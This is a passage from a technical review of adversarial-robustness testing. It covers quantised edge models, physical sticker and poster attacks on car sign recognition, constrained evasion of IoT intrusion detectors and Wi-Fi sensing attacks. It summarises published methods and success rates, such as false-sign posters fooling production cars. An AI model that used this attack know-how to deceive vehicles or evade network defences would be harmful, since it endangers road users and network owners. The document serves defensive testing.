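| 3.02 | 3.0 | 3.04 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 3.04 | 3.0 | 3.06 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose the compressed model rounds values to the nearest 0.1 and a perturbation changes a value by 0.02. Rounding erases the change unless it crosses a rounding threshold, in which case the change becomes 0.1. If the values are spread evenly between steps, this happens one time in five, so the average change is still 0.02. Rounding therefore makes the effect of a small perturbation erratic but does not reliably shrink it.

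Rounding also affects the input image. A camera usually outputs brightness in whole steps of 1/255, so a perturbation of 8/255 remains as eight steps. If an attack changes a pixel by less than half a step, rounding the image to 8 bits removes the change.

### Gradients on a staircase

A graph of the rounded value against the original is a staircase, with a slope that is zero on the flat parts and undefined at the jumps. A single rounding operation inside a network blocks the gradient of every calculation before it, so Huckelberry and colleagues could not run PGD directly on a quantised model.

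Attacks such as ZOO, which estimate the slope by comparing the results at x + h and x − h, have a related problem. The slope here would be 1 without rounding, but with h = 0.01 the estimate at x = 3.02 is zero, because 3.01 and 3.03 both round to 3.0. At x = 3.05, the two values round to 3.0 and 3.1, so the estimate is 0.1/0.02 = 5. Reducing h to 0.001 raises it to 50. Costa and Pinto estimated gradients this way for three versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. On average, 70.2% of the gradient entries were zero for the 32-bit version, 72.7% for the 16-bit version and 88.2% for the 8-bit version.

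A differentiable simulation avoids the problem that rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere. It rounds numbers in the forward pass, as the device does, but the backward pass treats rounding as if it left the number unchanged, giving it a slope of 1. This method is called the straight-through estimator. The resulting gradient is inexact, but it indicates how the output tends to change over several rounding steps.

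In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) compared attacks that use this shortcut with attacks that estimate slopes from scores. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 1 to 4 bits, rounding only the weights in some and also the activations (the outputs of the layers) in others. SPSA, like ZOO, needs only the scores, but its method of estimating slopes works better when the slopes are erratic. The table shows the percentage of images that the networks still classified correctly.

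| Network | No attack | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | C&W | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 89 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit weights | 88 | 19 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 88 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 73 |
| 1-bit weights and activations | 79 | 66 | 66 | 11 | 16 | 56 |

Rounding the weights alone gave no protection, because a network with rounded weights still responds smoothly to its input. Rounding the activations stopped ZOO on most images, but SPSA and C&W still succeeded on nearly all of them at 4 bits. A tester who used only ZOO would have mistaken this gradient masking for robustness.

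Costa and Pinto object to gradient attacks on quantised models like those they tested, which used the number format of TensorFlow Lite Micro, software for running networks on microcontrollers. The format divides the available bits between whole numbers and fractions differently from layer to layer. They argue that this makes exact gradients impossible, so a tester who converts the model back to 32-bit numbers and attacks it is measuring transfer. That is true, but it matters little if the tester then runs the finished images on the device. The converted model only has to supply gradients good enough to find candidate images, and running them on the device shows whether they work.

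### Does quantisation protect a model?

Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, give a geometric reason to expect some protection. They assume that a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions as fine as its weights allow. With q-bit weights and n inputs, the average distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary is then roughly

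1 / (2^(q + ½) · n^(3/2)).

By this formula, each bit removed from the weights doubles the distance to the boundary, so the boundary would be 256 times closer with 16-bit weights than with 8-bit weights. However, trained networks do not seem to use all the precision they have. In the researchers' tests on handwritten digits, accuracy hardly changed beyond 10 bits. Those tests used only FGSM, and higher precision improved accuracy for perturbations below about 0.01 but reduced it for larger ones.

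Costa and Pinto provide more direct evidence from models small enough for microcontrollers. They ran ten attacks on 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier, a person detector and a classifier of coffee-plant diseases. They chose attack settings intended to push the 32-bit model below the accuracy of random guessing, then used the same settings on the other versions. This may have made the quantised models look more robust, since the attacks were not tuned for them.

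The table shows the results for CIFAR-10. On unaltered images, the 32-bit model was 88.3% accurate and the 8-bit model was 87.5% accurate. The last column shows the 8-bit model's accuracy on images prepared using the 32-bit model.

| Attack | 32-bit accuracy | Average L2 change | 8-bit accuracy, direct attack | Average L2 change | 8-bit accuracy, images from the 32-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
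| ZOO | 24.7% | 0.31 | 87.5% | 0.00 | 39.6% |
| Square, L2 | 47.3% | 0.87 | 67.8% | 0.75 | 56.3% |
| Square, L∞ | 6.1% | 0.65 | 82.3% | 0.36 | 29.9% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 0.19 | 6.5% | 1.38 | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 0.77 | 13.0% | 2.08 | 66.2% |

ZOO reduced the 32-bit model's accuracy by 63.6 percentage points but did not reduce the 8-bit model's. The Boundary Attack reduced the 8-bit model's accuracy by 81 points, but it needed changes to the images about seven times as large as on the 32-bit model. Costa and Pinto conclude that quantisation moves the decision boundary further from the images. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) similarly concludes that quantised networks offer some resistance, because attacks need larger changes to succeed.

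But an attack may also need larger changes because it searches poorly when the model's output changes in steps, and the last column suggests that this happened. ZOO and both forms of Square Attack did more damage to the 8-bit model when they ran on the 32-bit model first than when they ran on the 8-bit model directly, which would be odd if the 8-bit model were simply more robust.

### Attacks carried over from the 32-bit model

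The strongest results against the 8-bit models came from gradient attacks on their 32-bit versions. The table lists four of them. Its second column gives the typical change to each input value, in brightness steps, calculated from the average L2 change.

| Attack on the 32-bit model | Typical change | 8-bit CIFAR-10 accuracy | 8-bit person detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.3–0.4 steps | 78.4% | 69.9% |
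| C&W, L2 | 0.3–0.4 steps | 75.7% | 50.5% |
| AutoAttack | 0.8–0.9 steps | 9.8% | 2.2% |
| C&W, L∞ | 1.2 steps | 5.6% | 3.3% |

The L∞ version of C&W changed the CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 0.26, about a fifth of the 1.38 that the Boundary Attack needed. Most of these images must therefore have a decision boundary within roughly 0.26, so the Boundary Attack's distance was larger mostly because it searched poorly.

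Costa and Pinto conclude that adversarial examples transfer poorly from 32-bit to quantised models. This is true of DeepFool and the L2 version of C&W, which look for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Many of their changes are below half a brightness step, so rounding the image to 8 bits can erase them. Both attacks also leave the image just across the 32-bit model's decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary is enough to restore the correct label. The Boundary Attack also leaves its images close to the boundary, which may be why they transferred poorly despite larger changes.

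A tester can avoid both problems by using the whole perturbation budget instead of stopping at the first success, and by rounding the altered image to whole brightness steps before checking it. Bernhard and colleagues made C&W continue until the wrong class led by a chosen margin. The altered images then transferred better between models of different precision, but the changes to them were larger.

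The person detector is the most striking case. Its 8-bit version kept 86.0% accuracy under a direct Square Attack, but only 2.2% on images that AutoAttack had generated against the 32-bit model, even though the largest change in each image averaged less than 0.005. The 8-bit detector was almost as easy to fool as the original, and the direct attack had missed nearly all of its failures.

Robustness gained in training seems to persist after quantisation. Costa and Pinto tested four defences applied during training, including adversarial training. Whenever a defence kept the 32-bit model's loss of accuracy under an attack below 20 percentage points, their criterion for protection, it did the same for the 8-bit model. However, adversarial training with PGD lowered the 8-bit person detector's accuracy on unaltered images from 91.0% to 78.5%.

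### Attacks through a substitute model

An outsider rarely has the 32-bit model, so Huckelberry and colleagues prepared their attacks on a substitute model trained with 50,000 labels from the 8-bit model. The table shows how the attack images, with ε = 8/255, affected the 8-bit and 32-bit models.

| Target | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 85.3% | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 32-bit | 84.8% | 51.1% | 40.2% |
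| Person detector, 8-bit | 86.1% | 73.4% | 75.7% |
| Person detector, 32-bit | 86.5% | 75.5% | 74.4% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by 47.3 points. Huckelberry and colleagues compare this with 19.7 points for the best score-based attack and argue that their method exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware. The comparison is unreliable because they took the other attacks' results from Costa and Pinto, whose models had slightly different clean accuracy and whose attacks used different perturbation sizes. For example, the L∞ Square Attack changed each value by only about 0.01, a third of the maximum change allowed in Huckelberry and colleagues' attack.

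The 32-bit results also contradict the claim that the weakness is specific to the hardware. The same method removed 44.6 points from the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, almost as many as from the 8-bit one, so quantisation made little difference to the model's vulnerability.

The attack lowered the 8-bit person detector's accuracy by only 10.4 to 12.7 points. The researchers attribute this to two-class models being harder to fool. That is hard to reconcile with AutoAttack's result on a detector from the same benchmark, where much smaller image changes cut accuracy to 2.2%. Poor substitute models are a more likely cause. They classified about 70% to 72% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85.6% for the target, and had trained on about half as many images.

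The manufacturer already has a far better substitute, the 32-bit model it made the product from, so it has no reason to use 50,000 queries to build a worse one.

### Compressed brain-signal decoders

All these results come from image classifiers. *AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested whether compression protects networks that read brain signals. The networks take electrical readings from 22 electrodes on a person's scalp and decide which of four movements the person is imagining. The researchers compressed a decoder called EEGNet in three ways: converting it to 8 bits after training, training it further with simulated rounding, and pruning it (setting the smallest weights to zero). They then attacked each version with 20-step PGD and five restarts, using straight-through gradients for the 8-bit versions.

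| EEGNet version | No attack | PGD, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| 8-bit, converted after training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| 8-bit, trained with simulated rounding | 57.45% | 22.52% |
| Half the weights pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% |
| 70% of the weights pruned | 25.96% | 24.01% |

Neither 8-bit version was more robust than the original. A second decoder, ShallowConvNet, gave the same result, with 42.39% accuracy under attack at 32 bits and 42.08% at 8 bits. Robust accuracy can mislead when read alone. The most heavily pruned decoder, in the last row of the table, has the highest accuracy under attack, but with four classes it does little better than guessing even without an attack.

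Rehman and Shafique also measured how well attacks transferred between versions:

transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack).

Images made to attack the 32-bit EEGNet did almost as much damage to the converted 8-bit version as a direct attack did, with a ratio of (57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57), or 0.994. The ratio was 0.963 for the half-pruned EEGNet and 0.897 for the half-pruned ShallowConvNet. A manufacturer that prunes its model should therefore attack the pruned version itself, which is possible because it still has usable gradients.

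The researchers also compared the directions of the gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Between the 32-bit and 8-bit decoders it was at least 0.996. Costa and Pinto had reported 0.99 for their coffee-plant model but 0.00 for their other two, and took this as a reason attacks transfer poorly. However, Costa and Pinto found 0.00 even at 16 bits, where rounding errors are tiny. If the gradients were at right angles, AutoAttack's images would be unlikely to have transferred so well, so the zeros more likely come from how Costa and Pinto converted the models back to 32 bits for the measurement.

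### When a simulation matches the chip

To check the simulation, Rehman and Shafique ran the 8-bit decoders on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. For EEGNet, the predictions from the board and the simulation matched on 97.4% of unaltered signals and 97.8% of attacked ones. For ShallowConvNet, they matched on about 95% of both. The mismatches largely cancelled out, so accuracy under attack on the board was within 0.6 points of the simulated figure for both decoders. The simulation is therefore good enough to estimate accuracy under attack, but not to prove that a particular signal fools the device. The test covered only one training run of each model, and the board used 32-bit numbers for some calculations. The board was also much more powerful than a microcontroller.

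Two devices that run the same 8-bit model file can produce different outputs for the same input. Each layer multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products into a 32-bit total, which is exact unless it overflows. The software then rescales the total to 8 bits, and implementations differ in how they round the result. If a rescaled total is exactly 30.5, one program may store 30 and another 31, and later layers can enlarge the difference.

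Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, measured how often this changes the final label. Five pairs of processors ran the same image classifier with the same scales on 1,000 images. The 32-bit version gave identical labels on every pair. The 8-bit version did so only on the pair that shared an integer kernel, the low-level routine that does the arithmetic. On the other four pairs, the labels agreed on 958 to 965 images. A Raspberry Pi 5 and a desktop processor, which resemble a device and a tester's workstation, agreed on 958. Accuracy stayed about the same, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the differences.

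A compressed model can produce identical outputs on different processors. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran two 8-bit image classifiers on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Raspberry Pi 5. The two processors used different arithmetic instructions, but their outputs matched byte for byte on all 500 images tested per classifier. They trace this to exact integer sums and to rounding after every layer, which removes small differences before they build up.

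The 8-bit model can produce different results on some desktop processors than on the device. These processors have an instruction that adds pairs of products and stores each sum as a signed 16-bit number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Two products of 255 × 127 add up to 64,770, so the processor stores 32,767, about half the correct value. ARM processors, which many small devices use, have no equivalent instruction. Running the 8-bit file on an older desktop computer may therefore test slightly different arithmetic from the device's.

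The two studies' results differ for one pair of ARM processors, the Cortex-A53 and the Cortex-A76. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that a small CIFAR-10 network gave identical outputs on both processors, while Shin found that a larger network gave different labels for 35 of 1,000 images. The studies used different networks and software versions, which may explain the discrepancy. A manufacturer can't assume that two chips will give the same outputs just because both are ARM processors. Neither study included a microcontroller.

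Much larger failures come from the software that converts a model for a specialised chip. When Shin supplied a quantised model to a Qualcomm accelerator, the chip's software ignored the model's quantisation scales. The model compiled and ran without an error message, but accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Another manufacturer's compiler rejected a model of the same kind. In both cases, only the chip maker's own quantisation process produced a working model, so the tester needs that process's output to build an accurate simulation.

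The software may also run a different kernel from the one the tester selected. In one experiment, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested a particular set of kernels, and the software accepted the request but used its default kernels. They found this out only from the records of each run and had to discard the comparison.

### How long the device takes to answer

Huckelberry and colleagues timed 1,000 queries on each of three microcontroller boards and multiplied the average time per query to estimate how long larger tests would take. The table compares the 50,000 queries needed for their substitute model with the roughly one million needed for the L∞ Square Attack (1,000 for each of 1,000 images).

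| Board | CIFAR-10, 50,000 queries | Person detector, 50,000 queries | CIFAR-10, about 1 million | Person detector, about 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 3.4 h | 2.2 h | 67.8 h | 43.9 h |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 1.8 h | 1.2 h | 35.3 h | 23.6 h |
| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.5 h | 0.5 h | 9.3 h | 9.3 h |

On the two slower boards, the person detector took about a third less time than the CIFAR-10 model. On the fastest board, the times were the same because the camera delivered at most 30 frames a second. The boards load each frame into memory without using the processor, so one frame can arrive while the processor works on another. The time for N queries is therefore approximately

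N × max(processing time per frame, 1/30 second).

The slowest board took about 244 milliseconds to process a CIFAR-10 image, much longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames, so a faster processor would shorten the test. The fastest board was already limited by the camera, which takes 9.3 hours to deliver a million frames at 30 a second. To go faster on one board, the tester would have to load images into memory another way, such as through a debugging connection, which would bypass the camera interface that an attacker in this scenario has to use.

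The tester also cannot assume that an 8-bit model will run faster than a 32-bit one. Shin found that 8-bit arithmetic made an image classifier about twice as fast on processors with special instructions for it, but 1.65 to 1.76 times slower on two processors without them. On the Jetson board, the 8-bit EEGNet was 2.09 times slower than the 32-bit version. A short timing run on the actual device is the only safe basis for planning a long test.

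A manufacturer that has the 32-bit model does not need to make a million queries to attack the 8-bit model directly with Square Attack. In Costa and Pinto's tests, the attack did more damage to the 8-bit models when it was run on the 32-bit models first.

### What to simulate and what to confirm on hardware

For a manufacturer with the model files, a suitable order would be:

1. Run 1,000 unaltered images through both the simulation and the device, and compare the labels one by one. If they agree on all 1,000, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 0.3%. If they agree on fewer than about 950, which is worse than the matched comparisons above, look for a fault in the conversion before attacking anything.
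2. Attack the 32-bit model and a straight-through simulation of the 8-bit model, using the full perturbation budget. Round each altered image to whole brightness steps and check that it is still within the budget.
3. Submit all the finished images to the device, including those that failed in the simulation. Count an image as broken if any of its altered versions fools the device.
4. Choose about 50 images that survived and attack them directly on the device, using scores if it reveals them and labels if it does not. At 1,000 queries each, this takes half an hour to 3.4 hours on the boards in the table.

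The fourth step looks for failures that exist only on the device. If it finds them for many of the 50 images, the simulation is missing something, and the tester should find out what before reporting a robustness figure. Finding none is only weak evidence that no such failures exist, because direct searches do badly on 8-bit models.

Changing the chip, the compiler or the runtime software can change the rounding even if the weights stay the same, so the first and third steps need repeating after any such change. They take 2,000 queries or a few more, which is about eight minutes on the slowest board.

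## From altered data to real sensors and network traffic

Submitting altered images to the chip shows whether the compressed model fails on them, but not whether anyone could make the camera produce those images or whether the product would then do anything wrong.

A product responds to a scene s with the action h(f(P(S(s)))). S is the sensor, P is the software that prepares its readings, f is the model, and h is everything that happens after the prediction, such as a threshold or a motor controller. A digital test changes only the numbers that f receives. An altered input is feasible for an attacker if it meets three conditions:

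- The attacker can create a scene, signal or packet whose effect survives S and P.
- The altered data obey their own format and physics. A packet count, for example, has to be a whole number.
- The wrong prediction changes what the product does after h.

### Altered signs in front of commercial cars

Many new cars read road signs with a windscreen camera and display them on the dashboard. Researchers had often fooled sign detectors with printed stickers, but nearly always on models they could download. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried such stickers on four recent cars from best-selling US brands. They used three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which add a printed pattern to a real sign so that a detector misses it. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they prepared each pattern using two public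 detectors and relied on it to transfer to the cars.

Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave five functions to test. With three attacks and two source detectors, there were 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on an empty rooftop car park in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

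Two combinations succeeded on all three drives and the other 28 failed on all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, whose speed-limit function withstood every pattern. In the original tests of transfer to other research models, the attacks' average success rate was 51.6%. Those earlier figures were also a poor guide to which attack would work on the cars. FTE had transferred best, at 89.8%, but failed on every car. RP2 had transferred only 18.9% of the time, yet it produced one of the two successes.

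The 6.67% measures how well three existing attacks transfer, not how robust the cars are. Three drives per combination are also very few. Wang and colleagues argue that they cannot calculate statistical significance for a combination whose results are all the same, but they could still bound the success rate. An attack with a true success rate of p fails three times in a row with probability (1 − p)³, which is still 5% when p is 63%. Three failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 63%, at 95% confidence.

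### When the car remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory was one reason for the low success rate. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory every time. These cars store a sign and its location until they have passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds.

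To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could store it. To make the car see a false sign, an attack has to work only once. Suppose that the car has m chances to store the sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability f, independently of the others. Then

success in hiding a sign = fᵐ
success in creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

With f = 50% and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and a false sign succeeds 96.9% of the time. The usual measure, the share of video frames on which the attack works, is 50% for both attacks.

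An attack's success usually varies with distance, so Wang and colleagues divide the detection distance d into n segments with success rates f₁ to fₙ. A car at speed v that needs time t to store a sign has k = d/(nvt) chances in each segment. The two formulas become

success in hiding a sign = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)ᵏ
success in creating a false sign = 1 − [(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)]ᵏ.

They applied the first formula to outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks, each tested on the research detector it was designed for. The table gives averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

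| Hiding attack | Success in its weakest 5-metre segment | Average over all segments | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 10.0% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 56.6% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 3.1% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that creates a false stop sign. It worked on only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its estimated success rate against a car with memory was higher, at 87.6%. Ranking the two versions by frame count would therefore have put the less effective one first.

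These estimates treat the car's successive views as independent, but the views share the same sign, light and detector. An attack that works on one view is more likely to work on the next, so the formula probably overstates the difficulty of hiding a sign and understates the difficulty of faking one. Memory also can't explain every failure, because the one car that did not remember signs withstood all the attacks on it, and the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. Poor transfer must account for at least part of the low success rate.

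The same arithmetic applies to a device that does not store locations. The contactless lift panel makes a decision every 740 milliseconds and responds after a single detection, so it makes 13 decisions while someone stands in front of it for ten seconds. A pattern that hid the person in 90% of frames, with each frame independent of the others, would keep them hidden for the full ten seconds only about 25% of the time. A pattern that caused a false detection in just 10% of frames, also independently, would trigger the panel within ten seconds about 75% of the time.

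### Posters that cars read as signs

A later experiment supports the prediction that false signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design posters that a detector reads as road signs but most people do not. They printed the posters 60 cm square and drove two production cars past them, ten times for each combination of sign type and position. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" sign on 97% of the drives.

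The change of goal explains only part of the rise from 6.67% to 97%, because the attack was also newer and the tests differed. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the posters showed a real sign. Only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life, so many passers-by might find one odd.

In outdoor recordings with a separate camera, a research detector identified the false stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The false speed limit worked in more than 96% of frames in all three conditions. A test in daylight alone would not have shown that the false stop sign was detected less often at night, although a car that remembers signs would need to detect it only once.

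Ma and colleagues also tested whether the false stop signs would make a car brake, running each attack ten times in a driving simulator. Their own poster made the simulated car stop every time, while SIB and two versions of another earlier attack never did. Detectors recognised the SIB poster only from about 15 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in 1.1 seconds. By the memory formula, SIB should usually get a false sign onto the dashboard display, but the simulated car detected it too late to react.

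### How a gradient step produces impossible traffic

An intrusion detection system monitors a network for attacks. Many such systems summarise each connection as a flow, a row of numbers such as its duration and packet counts, and use a model to classify the row. FGSM and PGD can alter these numbers as easily as pixels, but many of the numbers determine one another, which pixels do not.

The table shows an invented attack flow. The third column shows how a gradient step might change it, and the last column shows the same flow if the attacker waits longer between packets.

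| Field | Original | After a gradient step | After the attacker slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2.0 s | 2.1 s | 2.5 s |
| Packets sent | 10 | 10.4 | 10 |
| Packets received | 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Total packets | 20 | 20.7 | 20 |
| Packets per second | 10 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Shortest gap between packets | 0.10 s | 0.12 s | 0.12 s |
| Longest gap between packets | 0.11 s | 0.09 s | 0.14 s |

The flow in the third column could not occur on any network, because it has fractions of packets, its total does not equal the sum of its parts, and its shortest gap between packets is longer than its longest. A detector that misclassifies it has failed on an input it will never receive. In the last column, the attacker has changed only the timing, which sets the packet rate at 8 a second (20 packets in 2.5 seconds).

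*Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (Vitorino, Praça and Maia, 2023) calls a flow valid if a network could transmit it. The paper also requires coherence, meaning the altered flow must still achieve the attack's purpose. If a flood of requests slows down enough to look harmless, it may no longer overload the server, and the detector would then be right to classify it as harmless.

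Their attack learns which values and combinations of values occur in each type of malicious traffic and keeps its changes within them. They tested it on four detectors based on decision trees, using two public datasets, IoT-23 and Bot-IoT. All four were susceptible, and adversarial training helped. A random forest, in which many decision trees vote, was the least affected when the task was only to separate malicious flows from harmless ones.

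### Unconstrained and constrained tests of IoT detectors

An unconstrained test can give a very different impression of random forests. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) trained three detectors on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.23 million flows, and let FGSM and PGD change all 30 input features. The budget ε is in standard deviations, so 0.01 lets each feature move by up to a hundredth of its standard deviation. A random forest has no gradients, so they attacked it with examples made on the network they call a CNN (its layers are fully connected). The table shows accuracy.

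| Test | CNN | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The random forest's score of 26.8% is about what a detector would get by labeling every flow harmless, since 26.9% of the test flows were harmless. Raj and colleagues attribute the low score to the sharp thresholds in decision trees, which a tiny change can cross, and recommend the CNN for live networks.

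The evidence does not fully support the recommendation, because the altered features included the protocol, the timestamp and the flow's identifier, which an attacker cannot change by a small fraction. Raj and colleagues concede that their attacks produce broken packets. The timestamps may also explain part of the collapse in accuracy. If the researchers who built the dataset staged different attacks at different times, a random forest could learn to recognise an attack by when it happened, and a small shift in the timestamp would then ruin its accuracy. A manufacturer should remove such features and repeat the test before choosing a model.

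Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, restricted the attack to what an outsider can control. They sorted 13 features into three groups:

- The attacker can change the flow's duration, the number of packets sent and the number of bytes sent.
- Totals and rates change only as a consequence of those three.
- The replies, the protocol and the port numbers stay fixed.

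The attack moves the features under the attacker's control towards their average in harmless traffic. If a malicious flow lasts 0.5 seconds and harmless ones average 4.5, moving the duration 10% of the way gives 0.9 seconds. In each round, the attack tries all seven combinations of the three features, and it moves them further in the next, for up to ten rounds. It corrects any value that breaks the rules and stops once a substitute model classifies the flow as harmless. Altering a flow took less than two seconds on average, whatever the type of attack.

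Debicha and colleagues split the Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT datasets in half, giving one half of each to the attacker to train substitute models and the other to the defender. The defender's detectors all scored above 90% on ordinary traffic, but on the altered flows average detection fell to between 49% and 64%, depending on the type of model. One detector's rate for distributed floods on Bot-IoT fell from 100% to 14%. An extra filter, trained to recognise altered flows, raised average detection to between 60% and 74%.

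Feasible attacks can thus be quite damaging even though they alter only three features. That is fewer than FGSM alters, but they can change each one by much more than a hundredth of a standard deviation. The accuracy figures from the two 2026 experiments are not directly comparable because the data, features and models all differ.

The constrained test still leaves coherence uncertain because it evaluated altered flow records. For some types of attack, the average change in duration was as much as one second. Adding one second to a burst of 100 packets in 0.1 seconds lowers its rate from 1,000 packets a second to 91. Someone would have to send the slower traffic to a real target to find out whether it still did harm.

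The attacker's substitute was also unusually good because it learned from the same dataset as the defender's model. Detectors often depend on peculiarities of one network. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small detectors on one industrial dataset and tested them on two others. The best detectors relied mostly on broad categories of port number. The most influential category was 96 to 435 times as common in attack traffic from the training network as in attack traffic from the other two.

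Hakim and colleagues found no relation between a detector's adversarial robustness and how well it worked on a new network, so a manufacturer has to test both. They measured robustness with HopSkipJump on 100 flows. HopSkipJump normally makes fractional changes, but all 16 of their inputs were yes-or-no values, such as whether a packet carried a certain flag. Their robustness figures may therefore also be based partly on traffic that could not exist.

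### Changing a radio signal instead of a file

Some Wi-Fi devices can recognise what people are doing, because moving bodies change how radio waves travel. The router begins each packet with a known signal x, and the device receives y = Hx (ignoring noise), where H describes the effect of the room. The device calculates H = y/x, and a neural network classifies a series of these values as walking, sitting or another activity.

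A digital attack edits the values of H in the device's memory. An attacker at the router can only change the transmitted signal, from x to x + b. The device still divides by x and obtains

H(x + b)/x = H(1 + b/x).

With one transmitting antenna, this multiplies the readings at every receiving antenna by the same factor. A digital test might raise one antenna's reading by 10% and lower another's by 10%, which the router could not do. The router also has to set b before the room changes, whereas a digital attack can use the complete recording, as GENADA's does with sequences of sensor readings.

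In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) built an attack that works within these limits, to protect people from a device that monitors them without consent. The router predicts a suitable change from its own latest measurements, without knowing the device's model or when its recording starts. In a live test with programmable radios, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time, and 99.7% of data packets still arrived. This kind of test needs special equipment because ordinary Wi-Fi hardware does not let its owner alter the opening signal.

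The added signal was 4 decibels weaker than the original, or about 40% of its power. That would be an enormous perturbation in a photograph, but people can't see Wi-Fi signals. A more sensible perturbation budget for this kind of device is the share of data packets the attacker can tolerate losing.

### When digital tests overstate or understate the danger

A digital test overstates the danger when it counts changes that no attacker could make, or errors that the rest of the product corrects. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite earlier work in which attacks hid more than 70% of objects from a detector but had no effect on the complete driving system, because tracking and planning software made up for the missed detections.

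Nguyen and colleagues ran their own attacks on two small robot cars that steer by camera. They used FGSM and PGD to alter the images between the camera and the network, which assumes that the attacker has already broken into the car's software. PGD disturbed the steering, but its repeated passes also slowed the computer, so some of the disturbance may have come from delayed frames. An attacker with that access could instead overwrite the steering commands. When the researchers tried this, it caused large steering errors with hardly any extra computation.

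They also projected false lane markings onto the floor, which required no access to the software and again caused large steering errors. A digital test with ε = 8/255 would have excluded the projected lines because they are far brighter than that budget allows. Digital tests understate the danger when their budgets exclude such large, visible changes.

In another example, *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used RP2 to design two printed, bar-shaped stickers that covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four networks then classified photographs of the sign taken from four distances. They were right in only 6 of 16 cases, or 12 of 16 after a new form of training. Some of the errors may have come from covering part of the sign, regardless of what was printed on the bars. Photographs with plain bars of the same size would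 separate the two effects.

The two errors can occur in the same test, so they do not necessarily cancel out. A camera may pass a test at ε = 8/255 but fail against a sticker, or it may fail at 8/255 because of changes too faint for its lens to record. A manufacturer should therefore add a digital test that lets the attack use any colour within a limited area, at the sizes and angles the camera will see.

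### Using digital results to choose physical trials

Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car to drive past each of 14 signs three times, or about three minutes a drive. A workstation that makes 10,000 passes through a model each second would complete 1.8 million in that time. The researchers estimate that 30 drives per sign would take at least ten hours, and the daylight would change too much for the results to be comparable.

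The workstation's ranking of candidates can be wrong outdoors, though it is still sensible to search there first and try only the best ones outside. Ma and colleagues tested their false stop sign in 1,000 simulated scenes, with random sizes, backgrounds and rotations of up to 15 degrees. They also filmed it from straight ahead on a sunny day. The table shows how often seven detectors identified a stop sign.

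| Detector | Simulated scenes | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 92.8% | 94% |
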